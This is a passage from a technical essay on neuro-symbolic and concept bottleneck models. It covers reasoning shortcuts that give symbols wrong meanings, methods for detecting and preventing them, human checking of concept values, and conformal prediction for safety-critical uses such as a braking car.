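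An end-to-end car can also show detected objects on a screen. Training a network to output them may even improve its driving, much as auxiliary concept outputs gave Koh and colleagues their lowest error on birds. But the planner may not use these outputs. To test this, an engineer can delete a pedestrian from the list of objects and see whether the planned path changes. If it doesn't, the list probably doesn't determine the path. If it does, the list has some influence, but the planner may also receive image features by another route, so the engineer has to check all its inputs. A planner that receives a learned vector along with each named object can use information that the name doesn't convey, as the head of a concept embedding model can.

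A car can also combine the two designs by adding the small braking program described earlier to an end-to-end network. The program brakes whenever a separate detector reports a red light, and the network still has all the information in the image. But if the detector wrongly reports a red light in one frame in 1,000, then at 30 frames a second the car would brake for no reason about every 33 seconds on average. The program can reduce these false stops by waiting for several reports in a row, but the car then brakes later for real red lights, and the contract has to allow for the delay.

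## Whether learned symbols mean what the rules assume

The dashcam's encoder has so far learned *red* and *car* from images that people labelled for both concepts. Such labels are expensive, so developers of neuro-symbolic programs often train on the final answers alone. They connect the network to fixed rules and adjust its weights until the rules produce the right answers from its concept values. Nothing in this procedure specifies which of the network's outputs should mean "red light".

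*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews reasoning shortcuts, in which a neuro-symbolic system gives accurate answers that comply with the rules, but its concepts have the wrong meanings.

### Right answers from flipped concepts

Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and a rule computes their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the digits differ and 0 when they match. The training data contains the answers but not the digits. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 produces this table:

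| True digits | Right answer | Network's digits | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Every answer is right and every concept value is wrong. More data wouldn't help, because the table already covers every combination.

If the network reads each digit separately, this double flip is the only shortcut. A network that reads both digits at once can read each of the four pairs as either of the two pairs that have the same answer. That makes 2⁴ = 16 assignments of meaning, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

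The braking rule has the same weakness. Three of the four combinations of *red* and *car* lead to braking, and an encoder can replace each of these with any of the three. Of the 3³ = 27 assignments that always give the right decision, 26 are shortcuts. One of them swaps *red* and *car*. Another sets *red* to 1 when there is a red light or a car in front, and always sets *car* to 0.

### Why training doesn't correct it

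According to Marconato and colleagues, shortcuts arise only when the rules allow several assignments of meaning and the encoder is flexible enough to learn the wrong ones.

The training objective shows why the right assignment has no advantage. DeepProbLog, a widely used system that combines networks with probabilistic logic, maximises the logarithm of

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every combination c for which the rules give the answer y

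For a frame with a red light and no car in front, the sum includes "red light only", "car only" and "both". The encoder gets a perfect score if it gives all its probability to any one of them.

Limiting what the encoder can learn sometimes removes every shortcut. Suppose one network reads two digits from 0 to 9 separately, and a rule adds them. Pairs of equal digits have the sums 0, 2, 4, ..., 18, which are all different. If the network read every 7 as a 5, two 7s would add up to 10 instead of 14, and the training data would contradict it. In the exclusive-or task, two 0s and two 1s have the same answer, so a network can still read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 without getting any answers wrong. For tasks like addition, Marconato and colleagues cite a proof that low error in the answers forces low error in the concepts, but the link is weak. With two digits, the limit on concept error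 shrinks only with the square root of the answer error, so reducing the answer error a hundredfold lowers the limit tenfold.

The dashcam example would have no shortcuts if the network for *red* could see only the traffic lights and the network for *car* only the road ahead. When there is no reason to brake, both values must be 0. When there is only a red light, the road still looks clear, so *car* stays 0 and *red* must be 1 to trigger braking. The same argument fixes the meaning of *car*. But camera images aren't divided this way, and the network must also learn to find the traffic lights.

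### Shortcuts without leakage

Unlike leakage, a shortcut can occur when the concept values contain no extra information. In the exclusive-or example, each flipped value is already a hard 0 or 1, so rounding doesn't change it. The flipped value contains as much information as the true one, since anyone who knew about the flip could undo it. Parisini and colleagues' two leakage scores would both be zero for this network, although its concept accuracy is 0%.

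Some shortcuts do leak information about the decision. If the network sets *red* to 1 for either reason to brake, *red* reveals more about the braking decision than a true report of red lights would. A leakage test might detect this shortcut, but it isn't a reliable way to find shortcuts in general.

### Four digits and two sums

Because a shortcut depends on the rules, engineers can look for one before they train anything. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, April 2026) frames this search as a constraint problem. It treats the meanings of the network's outputs as the unknowns and the rules as the constraints.

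Their opening example has four outputs, n₀ to n₃, which should mean the digits 0 to 3. One way to picture this is that nᵢ is whatever the network calls a handwritten i. Each digit has to be the meaning of exactly one output, and there are two rules:

n₀ + n₃ = 3  and  n₁ + n₂ = 3

The output n₀ can mean any of the four digits, and the first rule then determines n₃. Two digits remain, so n₁ can mean either of them, and the second rule determines n₂. This gives 4 × 2 = 8 valid assignments:

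- (0, 1, 2, 3), which is the intended one, and (0, 2, 1, 3)
- (1, 0, 3, 2) and (1, 3, 0, 2)
- (2, 0, 3, 1) and (2, 3, 0, 1)
- (3, 1, 2, 0) and (3, 2, 1, 0)

The other seven are shortcuts. If someone confirms that n₁ means 1, only (0, 1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2, 0) remain. The paper's introduction gives the number remaining as four, but its appendix correctly gives two. Confirming that n₀ means 0 then leaves only the intended assignment.

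Takemura and colleagues prove that, for the rules to determine what each symbol means, it is necessary but not sufficient that swapping any two meanings breaks a rule. In their counterexample, three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and two rules require each output after the first to be one more than the previous one, counting 0 as the number after 2. Swapping any two meanings breaks a rule, but shifting all three by the same amount gives (1, 2, 0) or (2, 0, 1), which satisfy both rules.

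### Searching before training

Takemura and colleagues give the rules to a logic solver, check that the intended assignment of meanings to symbols satisfies them, then exclude that assignment and search for another. If the solver proves that no other exists, the rules determine the meanings. Otherwise, each assignment it finds is a shortcut.

They also prove how hard these questions are in the worst case:

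- Deciding that no shortcut exists is coNP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed shortcut quickly, but ruling them all out is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.
- Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting a formula's solutions.
- Finding the smallest set of fixes that removes every shortcut, from a given list of possible fixes, is NP-hard.

The searches on eight benchmark tasks each took about half a second or less, though they stopped after 10,000 assignments. The table shows how many shortcuts the solver found, first with no restriction and then with each value used exactly once. The last column covers a simple repair method. Starting from the unrestricted version, it repeatedly finds a shortcut, picks an output whose meaning is wrong and has that meaning fixed by hand.

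| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Each value used once | Meanings fixed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | failed |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | failed |

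The MNIST tasks use handwritten digits, Kandinsky and CLE4EVR use coloured shapes, and the last two are driving tasks. The repair succeeded on BDD-OIA only by fixing the meanings of all 21 outputs, and on Kandinsky only by fixing all eight, which left nothing for the rules to determine. The two failures are puzzling because each step fixes one more output, so the method as described should finish after at most 8 or 21 steps. The implementation probably differs from the description.

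The large counts may also overstate the problem. For the tasks without digits, Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight artificial examples, and adding training examples can remove shortcuts but not create them. A count of zero is therefore reliable, but a count of 10,000 may be much lower on the full dataset.

Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, a preprint from August, raises a different objection. Takemura and colleagues also analyse shortcuts as symmetries, meaning relabellings of the values that turn one valid assignment into another. Their definition assumes that every output takes its value from the same list, which isn't true of colour and shape, or of a red-light detector and a turning-lane detector. When Xu padded CLE4EVR's lists to equal length to fit the definition, 90.91% of pairs of valid assignments appeared to have no symmetry relating them. With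 a separate relabelling for each output, the figure was 0%. The problem doesn't affect the hand-worked examples or the complexity proofs, but the symmetry analysis needs Xu's correction before it is applied to a driving system.

### Which shortcuts training takes

A model may not learn a shortcut even when one is possible. Xu trained digit-arithmetic models ten times and found 94 cases in 40,000 evaluations where the answer was right but the digits were wrong. All of them occurred when the correct product was 0. This makes sense because when one digit is 0, the product is 0 however the network reads the other digit. None occurred at twelve other answers where Xu's analysis showed that shortcuts were possible. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 took the role of 0, all the errors moved from 0 to 7.

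These were occasional misreadings, unlike the systematic flip in the exclusive-or example. Xu estimates that independent mistakes would have produced about two thirds as many.

Training can also go wrong when the rules leave no shortcut. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, July 2026) trained several systems on the digits 0 to 4 with four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums fix the meanings of 0 and 1, but a network can read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2, and still get every sum right.

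Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 fixes the meaning of 2, and the other sums then fix 3 and 4, so every shortcut disappears. With this fifth sum, the digit accuracy of NeurASP, which trains a network through a logic solver, rose from 41.1% to 97.4%. A second version of NeurASP, with the same rules written more compactly, stayed at 41.1%. Logic Tensor Networks, which treats truth as a matter of degree, stayed at 19.1% even after two more sums. DeepProbLog's accuracy was 0.2% throughout, far below the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests a problem with training or the setup.

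Marconato and colleagues report a guarantee for rules without shortcuts. Under certain assumptions, including that the rules and the true concepts fully determine the answer, any model that fits the answers as well as possible has the right concepts. The guarantee doesn't cover a model whose training stops early or gets stuck at a poor fit, so checking the rules in advance can't replace testing the trained concepts.

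### Rules that training satisfies trivially

As with a constraint layer, a network that misses a red light still satisfies the rule "if there is a red light, brake". Training on such a rule can make such misses more common, because the network can reduce its error by learning never to report a red light.

Takemura and Inoue tested this with digits. They removed the label from every 6 and gave the systems a rule: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A system can learn what a 6 looks like from this rule, but it can also satisfy the rule by never classifying the upside-down image as a 9.

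| System | Upside-down 6s not called 9 | 6s recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no rule | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Semantic Loss | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| NeurASP | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 77.7% | 92.3% |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% |

In four of the systems, the rule's main effect was to make the network avoid the answer 9. The network trained with Semantic Loss, which adds a penalty when the rules are unlikely to hold, satisfied the rule every time but never recognised a 6.

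Takemura and Inoue's method represents the rules as a matrix in which each network output corresponds to exactly one logical statement. They think this correspondence discourages trivial solutions, but acknowledge it can't be the whole explanation, because NeurASP has a similar correspondence and failed. Their method also did less well in other tests, recognising 42.4% of the 6s in a second set of handwriting and 65.6% of the 9s when 9 was the missing digit in the first set. DeepStochLog, an earlier system, was better at recognising the missing digit in both tests on the first set. All these tests used digits, so there is no evidence yet on driving images.

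A two-way rule closes this gap for the dashcam. If the rule is "brake exactly when there is a red light or a car in front" and people have labelled the braking decisions, an encoder that never detects anything gets every braking frame wrong. But the 26 shortcuts remain because they already satisfy the two-way rule.

### One labelled example per concept

The most promising remedy gives the network a few labelled examples to anchor each concept. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turn every image into a vector z and average the vectors of the labelled images for each concept value to get a prototype. The probability that a new image shows value c depends on its distance from each prototype:

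p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − prototype of c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − prototype of c′‖²)

The sum runs over all the competing values c′. If the only candidates are "3" and "8", and an image's squared distance is 1 to the prototype of "3" and 3 to the prototype of "8", the model assigns probability 0.88 to "3". Training on the rules then moves each unlabelled image towards prototypes that satisfy them, with more weight on the ones it already resembles. An image of a 3 can still end up near the wrong prototype, but it has to move further to get there than to reach the right one.

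Andolfi and Giunchiglia added prototypes to DeepProbLog and other systems. They labelled one image per concept value for MNIST-EvenOdd, a digit task, and Kand-Logic, which uses patterns of coloured shapes. For BDD-OIA, they labelled 126 driving images with 21 concepts each, 2,646 labels in all. The table gives the F1 score for concepts, which combines the share of reported concepts that are correct with the share of real concepts that the model finds.

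| Task | DeepProbLog | Pretrained on the labelled images | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 4% | 55% | 96% |
| Kand-Logic | 25% | 91% | 94% |
| BDD-OIA | 8% | 5% | 16% |

The gain is large on digits, where prototypes clearly beat pretraining even though the pretrained model also received more than 150 altered copies of the labelled images. Pretraining does almost as well as prototypes on Kand-Logic, so most of the benefit there seems to come from having labels at all.

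On the driving task, the F1 score of 16% is double the original, but scores varied by about 15 percentage points between runs, and the concepts are too inaccurate to base a contract on. The model became less likely to merge different concepts into one, with a standard measure of this falling from 0.82 to 0.35. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's theoretical result assumes that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype, which is much easier to achieve with handwritten digits than with street scenes.

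Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested three other remedies on the digit task: labelling every 4 and 9, adding a term that encourages the network to use all the concepts, and training it to reconstruct the image from its concepts. Each alone left DeepProbLog's F1 score at 7% or less, while all three together raised it to 98%. With Semantic Loss, the same combination reached only 35%, compared with 98% for prototypes.

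### What a proof about a misnamed concept covers

Marconato and colleagues give an example of how a shortcut can defeat a correct proof. A car learns to stop whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light, but its encoder swaps the two concepts. The car still stops whenever it should, so testing its decisions doesn't reveal the swap.

Engineers then reuse the encoder in an ambulance. In an emergency, the new rule lets the ambulance cross a red light but requires it to stop for pedestrians. The engineers give a valid proof that the ambulance stops whenever *pedestrian* = 1. But when a person steps onto the crossing at a green light, the encoder outputs *red* = 1 and *pedestrian* = 0, so the ambulance drives on. When the light is red and nobody is in the road, the ambulance stops.

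The theorem is about a variable that the engineers named *pedestrian*, but in this ambulance the variable detects red lights, so the theorem does not apply to people. A robustness proof would not reveal the swap, because the variable can keep the same wrong value when any photograph is changed slightly. A trained network that stands in for a definition, such as Xie and colleagues' stop-sign detector, has the same problem if it learned its concept through rules.

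Engineers who change the braking rule can reuse the encoder's test results if the tests compared each concept value with a human label. Results from tests that checked only the final decisions apply only to the old rule.

### Labelled concepts and concepts learned through rules

Koh and colleagues trained their bottlenecks with a label for every concept on every training image. Swapping *red* and *car* would greatly increase the concept error L_C, so training directly penalizes the swap. Marconato and colleagues accordingly describe shortcuts as a problem for systems whose concepts have no direct labels. A labelled encoder can still leak, make ordinary mistakes or rely on misleading cues, but it is trained to match its outputs to the named concepts, and its concept error rate measures how well they match.

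When the encoder learns only through rules, whether its symbols mean what the rules assume depends on the rules having a single solution and on training finding it. The dashcam's braking rule has 27 solutions, so the first condition fails.

Labelling only some of the concepts gives partial protection. On Kand-Logic, the prototype version of DeepProbLog scored 94% when every concept value had a labelled example, 65% when one value had none and 42% when two had none. An engineer who skips the rare concepts to save money may therefore leave the ones that matter most for safety unprotected.

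Detecting a shortcut takes far fewer labels than preventing one. A single labelled frame with a red light and no car in front would expose a complete swap of *red* and *car*. If the encoder confuses them in only 1% of frames, about 300 randomly chosen labelled frames have a 95% chance of including at least one error. A team that can't afford to label its training data can still afford this test. Without it, a proof about *red* has not been shown to apply to red lights.

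## Checking concept values in use where proof is missing

A labelled test estimates how often *red* is wrong, but it can't identify the frames in which *red* will be wrong on the road. Because the value has a name, a person or a monitoring program can also check it while the system is running. A person who compares *red* with the image gets evidence about that image only. If a program flags doubtful values, engineers can measure how often the unflagged ones are wrong and write that error rate into the contract. Neither check covers every image the camera could take, so neither replaces the missing proof about the encoder.

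A check also has to remove more errors than it adds. Nobody can check a car's concept values 30 times a second, so the evidence about human checking comes from slower decisions.

### Phishing emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested human checking in two studies with 705 people in total. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Everyone classified ten items, chosen so that the model was right about eight. The table shows how often people gave the right answer with different kinds of help.

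| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the concepts raised accuracy by two or three points compared with showing only the answer, and letting them change the concepts added one point at most. None of these differences was statistically significant. The benefit was clearer for emails that the model got wrong. People who saw its concepts but couldn't change them classified 68% of these correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. A safety check matters most when the model is wrong, but the sparrow study found no significant difference in such cases.

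People changed only 22% of the wrong concept values for emails and 33% for sparrows, and about a third of those who could change values never did. They may have noticed more errors than they changed, because they could also respond to a wrong concept by rejecting the model's answer. They also changed 9% of the correct values for emails and 5% for sparrows, perhaps partly to see what would happen.

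These rates matter for any proof that depends on the concept values. If an encoder gets 10% of its values wrong, people correcting them at the sparrow rates would leave 6.7% of all values wrong and introduce errors in another 4.5%, raising the total to 11.2%. Corrections would reduce errors only if the encoder started with more than about 13% of its values wrong for sparrows, or 29% for emails. People might behave differently with a more accurate encoder, but Koh and colleagues' simulated corrections are too optimistic because they always supplied the true value.

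Changing concepts did seem to help some people with the sparrows. They were right about 88% of the photographs for which they changed at least one value and 79% of the others. Leaving out people who never changed a value raised accuracy in that group to 86%, significantly higher than with the answer alone. The people who used the feature may have been more careful, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because leaving out such people made no difference for emails. The sparrow study was also a favourable test, because the researchers chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the concept labels by hand.

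### Showing the evidence for a concept

People might catch more errors if they could see what a concept value is based on. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, base each value on example images called prototypes:

1. A segmentation network separates the image into parts, such as the hair and lips in a photograph of a face.
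2. The model compares each part with its prototypes, which are image parts taken from the training data.
3. The part receives the concept values of the prototypes it most resembles.

A table lists every prototype with its concept values, so an engineer can look for rows where the values don't fit the picture. In a dashcam version, "red light" might mean "looks like prototype 4 or prototype 9". The table is short enough to read, with 30 prototypes for coloured digits and 120 for faces. But a neural network still matches inputs to prototypes, and it could match a red coat to a picture of a red light even if every row of the table is correct.

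The model masks the rest of the image when it predicts a part's concepts. For the dashcam, this would stop pixels showing the type of junction from directly affecting *red*. But the segmentation network still receives the whole image, so some information about the junction could affect the part's outline.

To test whether editing the table can repair a model, Colamonaco and colleagues mislabelled 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s in the training data, which gave some prototypes the wrong concepts. Removing those prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. One edit to the table corrects every image that relies on that prototype, whereas an ordinary correction fixes one image. The researchers introduced the errors themselves and report no user study, so their results don't show whether someone who didn't know about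 the errors would find them.

The prototypes reduced accuracy only slightly. The model predicted bird concepts as well as an ordinary bottleneck did, although it treated each bird photograph as a single part. On faces, its concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.3% for the ordinary bottleneck.

*Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for showing where a concept appears in a medical image. The model converts the image into the internal code of an image generator and predicts concepts from that code. To locate a concept, a program changes the code to make the concept stronger or weaker, generates new images and marks the pixels that change most. It repeats this with changes of different sizes and keeps the regions marked in most of the repetitions. A doctor could then see whether a supposed lung abnormality is marked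 in the lung or somewhere irrelevant.

The model's average F1 score for concepts was 63% on skin lesions and 39% on chest X-rays, where an ordinary bottleneck also scored 39%. A doctor would therefore have many errors to catch. Fang and colleagues judged the marked regions by comparing example images with those from other methods. The skin dataset includes regions marked by people, but the researchers don't report how closely the model's regions match these. They also report no user study, so they haven't shown that either kind of display helps people find wrong concepts.

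### A tissue map of the retina

De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, tested a two-stage system on the real hospital task of using three-dimensional retinal scans to recommend how urgently a specialist should see a patient. The first network turns each scan into a map with 15 categories, covering anatomy, signs of disease and image artefacts. The second network uses the map to recommend urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only.

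On 997 patients, the system made the wrong recommendation in 5.5% of cases. The best two of eight experts, working from the same scans, were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8% of cases. The system never recommended only observation for a patient who needed urgent referral. An end-to-end network trained for comparison also had an error rate of 5.5%, so the interface did not measurably reduce accuracy. The map contains far more information than a short list of yes-or-no concepts, which probably helps.

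A doctor can compare the map with the scan. The system also runs five versions of the first network, and the doctor can view their maps in turn to see where they disagree. But the error rates above are for the system alone and don't measure how many wrong maps a doctor would notice. The map also does little to help formal verification, because the second network is deep and takes a whole three-dimensional map as input.

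The interface did let engineers replace one part. To support a scanner from another manufacturer, they only need to retrain the first network, and De Fauw and colleagues report that the system maintained its referral accuracy. This supports the argument that a stable interface lets engineers reuse the component behind it. But the test covered only 116 patients. An error rate of 5.5% would produce about six errors, so the test could easily miss a modest increase in that rate.

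All of these tests used past patients' records. EBioMedicine's *Advances in treatment and diagnosis of vision impairment*, which described the study, presented routine clinical use as a future prospect.

### Withholding doubtful concepts

A program can do some of the checking by withholding values that the encoder predicts with low confidence. Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso (2022), in *Learn to explain yourself, when you can*, built a bottleneck that withholds its concepts when the highest concept probability is below 0.75 and instead predicts the answer directly from the image. In one test, the model used ten concepts, such as "cat" and "ship", to decide whether small photographs showed living things. The researchers also removed some of the concept labels from the training data.

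| Concept labels removed | Images with concepts reported | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.3% | 96.4% |
| 25% | 42.3% | 95.9% |
| 50% | 11.0% | 95.6% |
| 75% | 0.5% | 95.5% |

Accuracy hardly changes, but in the last row the concepts determine only one answer in 200. A proof about the head would not cover the other 199. For the dashcam, braking when *red* is doubtful would be safer than letting another part of the network decide.

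The threshold also needs to apply to each concept separately. Checking only the highest probability was reasonable in this test because exactly one concept was true of each photograph. But in the dashcam, a *car* value of 0.9 would pass that check even if *red* was 0.5.

### Choosing the threshold from labelled frames

A threshold of 0.75 is arbitrary and may not give an acceptable error rate. Conformal prediction instead uses labelled examples held out from training to choose a threshold, and returns a set of possible values. *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies this method to the predictions of concept bottleneck models.

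Suppose engineers want a set that contains the true value of *red* with 90% probability. They label 99 frames, each from a different drive, and do the following:

1. Give each frame a score of 1 minus the probability that the encoder assigned to the true value. If there is a red light and the encoder outputs 0.8, the score is 0.2.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.6.
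3. For a new frame, include every value whose score would be at most 0.6, which means every value with a probability of at least 0.4.

If the encoder outputs 0.9 for a new frame, the set contains only "red light". At 0.1, it contains only "no red light". At 0.5, it contains both, and a cautious program would brake.

The 90% comes from ranking the scores. If the new frame comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true value. This holds for any encoder, but an inaccurate one produces larger sets.

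A more accurate encoder can also produce empty sets. If the 90th smallest score were 0.3, each value would need a probability of at least 0.7 to enter the set, so an output of 0.5 would leave it empty. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) builds sets of possible answers from concept values and treats an empty set as a reason to reject the input.

The argument assumes that the frames are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 frames is equally likely. *From predictions to confidence intervals* (2025) states this as a condition of the theorem. The assumption fails if the 99 frames come from daytime drives and the new one comes from a night drive. If the true value has a score above 0.6 in 40% of night frames, the set contains it only 60% of the time, and the engineers can't detect this from the calculation. Night driving therefore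 needs its own calibration as well as its own error budget.

The 90% is also an average over all frames, so the rate for frames with red lights may be lower. To limit missed red lights, engineers can calibrate on 99 frames that all show a red light. If the 90th smallest score is again 0.6, a program that brakes whenever *red* is at least 0.4 will brake for a new red light with at least 90% probability, as long as conditions stay the same.

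This probability is still far too low for a car, and higher probabilities require more labels. A 99.9% guarantee takes at least 999 labelled frames, and limiting errors to one in ten million takes almost ten million. With fewer labelled frames, the calculation can guarantee the result only by including every possible value.

### Sets for several concepts

A proof about the head can treat these sets like "unknown" values, by showing that the car brakes for every combination of values in them. But the sets must contain the right value of every concept at once. By the union bound used in the error budget, a 90% guarantee for both *red* and *car* requires 95% for each, and the same guarantee for 112 bird concepts requires about 99.91% for each, which takes at least 1,119 labelled images.

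In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) use the rules to make the sets smaller. They compute a set of concept combinations and a set of answers, then remove from each anything that has no match in the other. If the dashcam's concept set contains "red light only" and "neither", and its answer set contains only "brake", the method removes "neither" because it doesn't lead to braking.

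The smaller sets have a weaker guarantee, because an error in either original set can now remove the truth. If the answer set wrongly contained only "drive on", the method would remove "red light only" instead. When both original sets have a 90% guarantee and the rules are correct, the revised sets have only an 80% guarantee. On chest X-rays, the revision reduced the average number of concept combinations per set from 5.3 to 2.9, but the share of sets containing the true combination fell from 91% to 83%. The larger original sets therefore seem preferable for a braking system.

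Conformal sets can also expose a reasoning shortcut. Bortolotti and colleagues tested a version of DeepProbLog that had learned to read pairs of digits from the answers alone. Its best guess at the pair was right 13% of the time. With a coverage target of 90%, the concept sets contained all 100 possible pairs before the revision and about 12 afterwards. An engineer who saw all 100 pairs would know not to rely on the digit values, even if the system's answers looked good. Calibration still needs images with labelled concepts, so a team that trained its encoder without any would have to label some.
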